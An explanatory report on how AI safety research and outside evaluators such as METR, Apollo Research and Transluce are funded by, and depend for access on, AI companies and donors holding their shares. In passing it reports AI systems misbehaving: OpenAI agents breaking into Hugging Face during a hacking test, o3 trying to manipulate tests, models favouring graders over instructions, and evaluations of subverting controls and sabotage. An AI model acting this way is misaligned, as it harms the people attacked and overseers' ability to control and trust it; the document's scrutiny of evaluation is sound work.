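Critics of company funding argue that a company will prefer safety research that also improves its products. The subjects listed for the Fast Grants give this argument some support. One was adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to attempts to make it misbehave, which any company selling a model to businesses would want. Another was "scalable oversight", the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. Better oversight could make a powerful model safer and also help a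 company train it to do more profitable work.

The first subject on the list was "weak-to-strong generalisation", the study of whether a weaker supervisor can reliably guide a stronger model. OpenAI's Superalignment team published its own paper on the subject the day it announced the grants. Outside researchers who took it up would extend the company's research programme for less than it would cost to hire them. A study of whether OpenAI should delay its next model, or of how courts should hold AI companies liable, would not have fitted the list.

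But the list came from a technical team that wanted technical research, so its omission of law and policy is weak evidence of a commercial motive. OpenAI's non-profit also funded other kinds of work, including $395,000 for a project on ethics and journalism at New York University. Some of the technical subjects had no obvious early payoff. For example, nobody could sell a method for supervising superhuman AI in 2023, because superhuman AI did not exist.

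Defenders of company grants reply that AI companies pay for technical work that few others understand well enough to fund. OpenAI's researchers could judge a proposal on the inner workings of language models faster than most charities or government panels, and they promised an answer in four weeks. They also knew which experiments had failed and could advise on new ones. Hiring would be a better way for a company to get more of its own research, but Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told DIGIT that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions.

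This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The Alignment Project uses company money, but a government institute with its own technical staff selects the grantees, so sponsors no longer have to choose them because expertise is scarce elsewhere. Philanthropic funders also provided some support. Open Philanthropy granted Redwood Research alone about $25 million, two and a half times the whole Fast Grants programme. Still, only companies can offer access to their models and staff, along with far more money than they have spent so far. DIGIT called The Alignment Project's £27 million a "rounding error" beside the sums going into AI development.

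Commercial incentives may affect how long a company supports a subject more than which subject it announces. OpenAI funded research with no immediate product, but within five months it dissolved the team behind the grants. Leike wrote when he left that safety had taken second place to products. If the research had been central to OpenAI's business, the team would probably have lasted longer, and the grants might have too. Researchers who want to spend ten years on a problem with no commercial use therefore have more reason to worry about funding for the third year than for the first.

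## How outside evaluators are paid and given access

An evaluator may have nothing left to test if an AI company stops cooperating, even if the company never paid it. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies, but much of its work depends on their models and permission. A university group that loses a company's grant can usually carry on with its other work.

### METR's income

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR says its first large-scale funding came from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and the UK's AI Security Institute. With this many funders, METR could probably lose any one of them without closing, although it does not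 say how much each provides.

METR earns a small part of its income as a fee from the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The fee is for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR therefore advises a regulator of the companies that give it access to their models. A company could hold this against METR, but it might also hesitate to refuse access to an organisation that the regulator trusts.

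METR used to accept some donations from people who worked at AI companies, but by late 2026 it refused any gift "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy Americans often give through an account at another charity, which sends the money where they recommend. A ban on gifts from employees alone might have missed such gifts. The rule does not mention former employees or other people who hold shares in AI companies. An employee could also give to a pooled fund whose managers then chose METR on their own judgement.

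Some evaluators could not afford to follow METR's current rule. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI provided 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and the rule would prohibit accepting any of that money.

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In the six months to August 2026, donors committed about $71 million to it. A commitment is a promise to pay that can cover several years, so doubling this figure wouldn't give METR's annual income. If donors paid the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year; over five years, it would receive about $14 million a year, hardly more than in 2024. METR also can't count on raising as much in the next six months, because donors who have just promised several years of support are unlikely to do so again soon.

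Until the money arrives, these commitments carry the same risks as any other unpaid tranche, though no AI company can cancel them.

### Free tokens and the Frontier Risk Report

METR uses the free tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for testing those companies' models, so the companies are helping with its everyday costs. METR doesn't give a value for the tokens in its account of its funding, so an outsider can't calculate what share of its budget they would represent.

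METR could replace some of this help by paying for it. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and METR could probably afford a good deal of this with its new funding commitments. But it could not buy inside information about how a company uses its own AI agents.

METR needed companies to volunteer for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report because it could not have studied their internal AI agents properly from outside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR describes the report as a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" risk, which is roughly the danger that AI agents inside a company start operating outside its control.

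METR gave the companies the option of leaving silently. This probably made cautious companies more willing to join, and it may have been necessary to get four large competitors into one report. But it also makes the report harder to interpret. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing alarming draft findings about its agents, the published report would cover only the four that stayed, and readers would not know about the fifth. There is no public evidence that this happened.

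A company can benefit from the option to leave even if it stays. While METR is writing, it has to consider that a dispute over one paragraph could make it lose everything it has learned about that company. The company would lose much less by leaving, since nobody would hear that it had left.

METR published a statement on how its relationships with the companies shaped the process. A statement like this is more useful than a general assurance of independence because readers can take the influence into account, although they still have to guess how much difference it made.

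### The promise of "employee-like access"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Two researchers from METR and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned in their report that these agents' judgement was much worse than human researchers'.

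On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access".

Nobody had settled exactly what that meant. Nine days later, the research organisation GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which interpreted the promise as covering a company's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports published by evaluators at least every quarter. At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new programmes might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

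In its own proposal in October, METR said that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the company's training code.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo works on scheming, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table combines OpenAI's terms with those the evaluators announced.

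| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unclear | METR does not accept money from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Scope | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
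| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI removes confidential information |
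| Follow-on work | Unclear | A broader assessment of monitoring, if both sides agree on its scope | About eight weeks in early 2027, intended but not final | Unclear |

Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. In its announcement, OpenAI turned this into four claims for Apollo to test: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

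OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data would make OpenAI look bad. Apollo may find it hard to tell which reason applies, because a training record could be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's explanation without seeing the record.

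OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms in his newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from these interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable, but it doesn't let readers learn what the employee said.

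Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developer intended. Its staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. They can also run some of their own tests, so they do not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's methods.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce describes this committee as independent, though the foundation is connected to OpenAI, the company under assessment. If OpenAI's tests missed serious deception in the internal model but caught it in every released one, Transluce could tell the committee, but the public would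 read only about the released models. Transluce is allowed to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

METR's assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

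OpenAI "preliminarily agreed" to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides still had to settle its scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* made this assessment sound more certain than it was by reporting that METR would carry out two assessments.

Unlike the other three, Goodfire does its work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If so, Goodfire does not seem desperate for OpenAI's money. Even so, an organisation that helps a client fix a training run is poorly placed to judge whether the client should have started it.

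### Why access works like revocable funding

An evaluator such as METR could save part of this year's donations for a bad year, but it cannot save up access to an unreleased model. If OpenAI ended an assessment halfway through, the evaluator could still pay its staff, but the study would stop.

The evaluator may also bear most of the cost. Suppose an unpaid evaluator assigns six people, each costing $20,000 a month, to a four-month assessment. If the company withdraws access after three months, the evaluator will have spent $360,000 of its donors' money and may have a study too incomplete to publish with confidence. A contractor could at least ask the company for three months' fees. Refusing payment removes one source of influence, but it can increase the evaluator's losses when access ends.

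A company can limit an outside assessment by giving the evaluator little time. In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had been given longer with the earlier o1 model. METR warned that further effort would probably have revealed higher performance. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

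Less than three weeks after announcing its pilot with OpenAI, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had announced that Apollo would receive selected public and unreleased models, along with training and monitoring records.

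The two sides may have understood the agreement differently, or OpenAI may have reduced what it was willing to provide. Either way, Apollo could not get the missing material from anyone else. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI decides on every request for more access during the pilot. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, but the published terms do not give an outside body the power to settle it.

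The prospect of another engagement can put pressure on an evaluator even when no money is involved. Transluce's six-week assessment should end in mid-January, and OpenAI has said that the planned follow-up would give Transluce deeper access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce will therefore probably be finishing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second assessment. It might think that softening its summary is worthwhile for the chance to study release decisions, which matter more than the tests alone.

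Working with several companies would only partly reduce this pressure. If one company ended its access, the evaluator would still have other work, but it could not finish its study of that company.

OpenAI has named the evaluators publicly and could not quietly exclude one halfway through an assessment, so its concern for its reputation gives them some protection. They have less protection after a pilot ends on schedule, because OpenAI can choose not to offer another.

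### The criticism and OpenAI's replies

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Conversations between engineers may show whether anyone noticed any misbehaviour recorded during a model's training, and what they decided to do about it.

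Apollo's conditions also make informal conversations difficult. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem without telling a manager is unlikely to accept that.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. It is unclear whether the dismissals were justified, but even if they were, colleagues might decide that helping an outside evaluator is not worth the risk.

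One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access in his last week. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

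These researchers knew how OpenAI handled outside evaluators, although they had just lost their jobs there. Two outside evaluators have made statements that support their central complaint, so it does not rest on their word alone. Transluce, which accepted OpenAI's terms, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo has also said that its terms do not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

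OpenAI disputed the criticism but did not claim that the evaluators would have the same access as its employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said they would have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said that standards for embedded assessments did not yet exist and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming what evaluators learned informally.

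Some restrictions are reasonable, because a stolen copy of an unreleased model could be dangerous and training methods are valuable to competitors. OpenAI allows Transluce to raise objections with its executives and a board committee, which is more than many outside researchers get. But security doesn't explain every limit, since an evaluator allowed to read sensitive training records on a company device could presumably read selected Slack messages under similar controls.

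OpenAI's claim that this is a first phase is plausible, since it already intends to do more work with Transluce and METR, but the follow-on agreements do not exist yet. Transluce's six weeks fall well short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended, and part of that time falls over Christmas and New Year. If its second engagement lasts eight weeks, Transluce will have had 14 weeks in total, but still no standing right to return.

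Mowshowitz made a more basic criticism in thezvi, arguing that none of the four projects does the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may discover that models attempted subversion during internal use, and METR may find failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, but neither finding would necessarily show whether managers ignored a rule when they let a model stay in use.

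He also noted that OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House document signed in September and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the White House document without fulfilling Altman's stronger pledge.

### Whether the evaluators are independent at all

Mother Jones went further than most critics, arguing that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its claims carefully, but the evaluators' announcements support most of its account of the restrictions.

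Outside evaluators have several times published findings that the companies would prefer to keep quiet, which suggests that they have at least some independence. In 2025, METR reported that o3 had tried to manipulate tests in its own favour, even though METR depended on OpenAI for early access. METR also published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which was one of OpenAI's worst public failures. OpenAI still chose METR as an embedded assessor later.

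Apollo Research has also published unwelcome results. Its *Scheming research* reports that a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores on the tests and better results than the human comparison group. The tests measured what the model could do, not whether it would sabotage anything in normal use. On the same day in February 2026, Apollo reported that it had declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore had no clean result from Apollo to cite, although a refusal is not a negative finding.

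Some criticism has come from joint projects. Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over a user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI evidently does not try to suppress every result that makes its training look bad.

Apollo's complaint in December is perhaps the strongest evidence, because Apollo made it during the pilot, when OpenAI still controlled its access. An evaluator afraid of offending OpenAI would more likely have waited until the work was over.

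These examples show that evaluators can publish some unfavourable findings, but not how many others went unpublished. If an evaluator made ten such findings and a company blocked three, the public would see seven critical results and might conclude that the evaluator was free to publish whatever it found.

OpenAI's approval rights have given it the power to block some publications. *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) collects AI companies' answers to safety questions from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In it, OpenAI said these rights applied to findings from before a model's release. OpenAI also had the final say over system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. An evaluator who did honest work could therefore have been unable to correct OpenAI's account of it in time.

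The subject of a finding also matters. A developer may benefit from a report that its model cheats on tests, because it can then try to fix the problem, but it gains much less from a report that its executives ignored a warning. Most of the examples above concern the behaviour or abilities of models, so they are better evidence that evaluators can criticise a company's products than that they can criticise its decisions.

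The new agreements give evaluators the right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work, which Epoch did not have when it built FrontierMath. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If OpenAI refuses the requests most likely to reveal a serious problem, readers should at least be able to see that pattern, provided Transluce can describe the requests in enough detail.

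## Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, but this rule would not stop it from taking a grant from a foundation that owns AI company shares. If the shares fell, the foundation would have less to give. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies can therefore still have funding that depends on their share prices.

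### How a share price affects a grant

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion in the shares of one AI company, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. An evaluator receives $5 million of that $500 million. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation's assets fall to $7 billion and its giving to $350 million. If it cuts every grant by the same proportion, the evaluator gets $3.5 million. The general rule is:

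fall in giving = share of the donor's assets held in the company × fall in the share price

In the example, the fall is 60% × 50% = 30%. The foundation could reduce the effect by spending a larger fraction of its assets for a few years, though this would leave less for later.

A sponsor can cancel a contract or ask for changes to a draft, but an AI company has no such power over a foundation that owns its shares. The company's managers may not even know which organisations the foundation supports.

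The share price also gives a single evaluator little reason to stay quiet. Suppose a critical report lowers the company's share price by 2%. The foundation's assets would fall by 1.2%, and the evaluator's grant would fall by $60,000. If the report instead annoyed the donor enough to end the grant, the evaluator would lose $5 million. The risk that the donor ends the grant is therefore a much bigger threat to independence than the share price, unless the report is damaging enough to make the company fail.

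### Moskovitz's shares and Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They did not disclose which nonprofit. Moskovitz has since said the shares are "entirely in our foundation".

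Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million and later at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and $12 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock-market debut later that year. The $7.7 billion and $12 billion figures are upper limits and assume that the nonprofit has kept all its shares.

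Moskovitz and Tuna's main foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion. It has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, but the couple co-founded it and their fortune has supplied most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

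Since 2017, the two bodies have directed about $336 million to AI safety research. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts this at 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding. Good Ventures was set up to give away a Facebook fortune, so much of that money probably did not depend on Anthropic's value. Future grants may depend on it more. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $1 billion because it expected much more funding. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might "grow a lot".

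Coefficient Giving also advises other wealthy people, and it opened this service to major donors generally in November 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Coefficient Giving could therefore influence where people donate new AI fortunes without holding any of the money.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The round raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), so its investors together bought at most about a fifth of the company. Tallinn's share is not public, and he told the Estonian press that several later rounds had diluted it considerably, so any estimate of its current value is a guess.

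Jaan Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is an observer on Anthropic's board, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

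SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has cut the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. This suggests that Tallinn's investment does not protect Anthropic from criticism, although SaferAI might have given it a lower score still with a different funder.

### Anthropic's founders and employees

In January 2026, Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. At the price of Anthropic's stock-market debut, it was worth $112 billion. The increase came from a rise in the share price, and a fall would shrink the pledge. The pledge also names no recipients, so no safety organisation can budget for any of it.

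About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme under which the company matches their gifts of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one share for each one given by newer staff. It told regulators that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimates that the employees' pledges are worth $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The final amounts will depend on the share price and on whether employees keep their pledges.

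The match makes it harder to separate an employee's gift from the company's. If a long-serving employee gives shares worth $1 million to an evaluator and Anthropic adds $3 million, the employee has chosen the recipient but the company has provided three-quarters of the money. An evaluator that accepts staff donations but refuses company money would have to decide whether to keep the $3 million. Transluce describes its gifts from Anthropic's staff as coming from their personal holdings, which suggests that it distinguishes staff donations from company money.

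Anthropic has given 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion, to its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a grant from it would be company money.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. AI Coachella Valley (2026) values this stake at roughly $220 billion, based on a March 2026 funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The dollar value depends on what private investors agreed to pay, and five months earlier the same stake was worth about $130 billion.

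The foundation had few other assets before it received these shares, so nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI, and a 50% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation close to half its assets. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, also have a fortune from Facebook.

The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's directors, so it is more like a sponsor than an outside shareholder is. Its grants don't have to favour OpenAI. For example, it funds the Youth AI Safety Institute, which gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating. But a recipient could reasonably assume that the foundation cares about OpenAI's reputation as well as its share price.

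### The September 2026 allegations about METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access and named METR as an example. Two days later, the Substack writer Kevin Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly 5 million views within days.

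He argued that the Moskovitz shares funded both METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accused of spreading "AI Doom". He said the reporting creates alarm, METR offers the remedy, and both need Anthropic to keep growing. Public records or the parties' own statements support some of the financial links, while others are inferences.

| Bass's claim | Support for it | What is missing |
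|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares | Moskovitz says they are in "our foundation" | Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| The shares are worth over $7.7 billion | Forbes' ceiling of 0.8%, at the May valuation | The number of shares |
| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | The filing reports $10.1 billion in total assets | A breakdown from the same date |
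| Good Ventures' money supports METR | Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022 | A current grant, or its share of METR's income |
| The same money supports Tarbell | Coefficient Giving lists two awards totalling $3.7 million, and Tarbell says it supplied most of its funding as of 2025 | Evidence that the money came from Anthropic shares |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR uses free tokens from AI companies | Any payment |

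Whether Bass's claim about the portfolio is correct depends partly on when the assets were valued. Dividing the shares' $7.7 billion value by the $10.1 billion in the filing gives 76%, but the filing may have counted the shares at their earlier value of $500 million. In that case, Good Ventures had $9.6 billion in other assets. If those assets kept their value, the shares would have been about 45% of the portfolio in September and about 56% at the valuation of Anthropic's debut. Bass's claim could therefore have been wrong when he made it and right a few weeks later. If a different nonprofit holds the shares, the claim was wrong throughout.

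Money from Moskovitz could also reach METR through the pooled funds that support it. But *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concluded that METR had deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money and found other donors, which is almost the opposite of what Bass concluded.

Protos said it had not evaluated whether the allegations were true. World Journal's *稱找第三方評鑑風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論* also said they still needed checking, but misreported the value of the stake as $770 million. The payroll claim conflicts with a statement by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, that METR accepts computing resources but no money from the leading AI companies. According to its conflict-of-interest policy, METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company.

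Berger replied for Coefficient Giving that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. This corrects a detail but doesn't resolve the broader concern, because Coefficient Giving recommends how to spend the couple's money whichever nonprofit holds the shares. Critics also pointed to the publicly known marriage between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, and Anthropic's president, but the marriage is not evidence of a payment to METR.

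Bass inferred that METR could not afford to disrupt Anthropic's growth and wrote that nobody could trust METR's assessments, but he did not identify any finding that METR had changed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR recently questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

Two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) made a stronger criticism of METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which did not rely on the Moskovitz shares. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that comparable ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's access at any time. That month, Anthropic had announced an eight-week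 agreement giving METR access to employees and internal transcripts. This access matters more to METR's independence than changes in the value of a donor's shares, because only Anthropic can provide it.

### Reluctance to criticise the company behind the money

Donors who hold shares in AI companies may influence research most by choosing which groups to fund. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is making AI safer will probably prefer to fund a group that tests the company's models over one that campaigns to shut it down. No one has to ask the first group to soften its findings or tell the second why it was turned down. If thousands of employees separately make the same choice, the campaigning groups could be left short of money.

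This argument assumes more agreement among the employees than may exist. Some probably disapprove of parts of Anthropic's strategy and would welcome outside criticism. Many joined because they considered AI dangerous, and they might reward an evaluator for finding a serious fault. There is no public breakdown of their gifts to show which tendency is stronger.

The pressure is greater where a recipient has few alternatives. The founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety platform, said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. He did not claim that Anthropic was involved, but an applicant who sees only one large funder has a reason to guess what it wants to hear. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also points out that no mechanism would stop Karnofsky's job at Anthropic from influencing a grant,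 though it found no sign that this had happened.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Many recipients can also lose income at once, even if none has offended anyone. This happened in November 2022 to organisations supported by the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making programme of a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the start of September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. On 10 November, as customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

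When FTX collapsed, organisations lost grants they were counting on but had not yet received. FTX's customers and other creditors might also have a claim to grants that had already been paid. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluations team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to those customers and creditors. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers told a court in 2023 that the Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and sought records of how it had used the money.

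Having to return a grant can do more damage than losing the next one. Suppose a group spends $200,000 a month and has $2 million in the bank, half of it from a donor that has gone bankrupt. If the donor's future payments stop and no other income arrives, the group's money will last ten months. If it must also return the $1 million, the rest will last five. A director who cannot tell whether creditors will ask for the money may have to leave it unspent, which limits hiring in much the same way as returning it.

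The collapse removed about $32 million a year from AI safety, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Organisations that lost grants then had to compete for money from the remaining funders, and the field became more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023.

FTX was a large shareholder in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried led the company's $580 million funding round in 2022 (Albergotti, 2024, *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation*). The bankruptcy trustee first tried to sell the shares, then waited for them to rise. FTX had paid $500 million for its stake, which sold for $884 million in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The proceeds went towards repaying customers because the donor's creditors came first, so the Future Fund's grantees gained nothing from the successful investment.

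A source in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that money from employees who had earned their shares legitimately would be safe from the sort of clawback that followed the FTX collapse, even if the whole AI industry failed. If AI shares slumped, recipients could keep what they had already received, but they might lose unpaid pledges and future gifts.

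Those losses could still be widespread. Staff donations made up 38% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, for example, so if they halved, it would lose 19% of that revenue. The same slump could leave Tallinn, the Moskovitz nonprofit and the OpenAI Foundation with less money to make up the difference. One charity director told the Associated Press that effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they will do the most good, had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders offers less protection when they own the same shares.

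### Selling the shares, separate managers and gifts to critics

Donors can stop depending on the company's share price by selling their shares. If the imaginary foundation sold its $6 billion of AI shares and bought a mix of unrelated assets, a later fall in the AI company's price would no longer affect its grants. Anthropic's stock-market debut makes selling easier, although many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may not want to sell even then. Before the debut, buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, according to Transformer, and many staff seemed to think the company was still undervalued.

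Donors who sold their shares would still have friends at the company and believe in its mission. Having a separate manager choose the grants helps reduce the influence of these ties. Coefficient Giving does this for Moskovitz and Tuna. Many employees can use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation, but the separation is weak if the charity nearly always follows the recommendation. Even a manager that makes its own decisions hopes for further contributions from the donor, as the administrator of a company-funded pool does from the company.

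Funding critics is better evidence that a donor tolerates criticism than promising not to interfere. Tallinn's support for SaferAI is the clearest example here, since SaferAI has repeatedly lowered its score for a company he invested in. The evidence would be stronger if SaferAI published how long his commitment lasts, because readers could then see whether he renewed it after each lower score.

### What donors and recipients would have to disclose

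To check how much an evaluator depends on its donors, a reader needs to know how much of its income each large donor provides, when each commitment ends, and how much remains unpaid. For donations from company staff, the evaluator would also have to report any company match separately and say whether it received shares or cash. Transluce already publishes the combined proportion of its income that comes from each company's employees. This is more useful than a list of names because it shows how much income would be at risk if one company failed.

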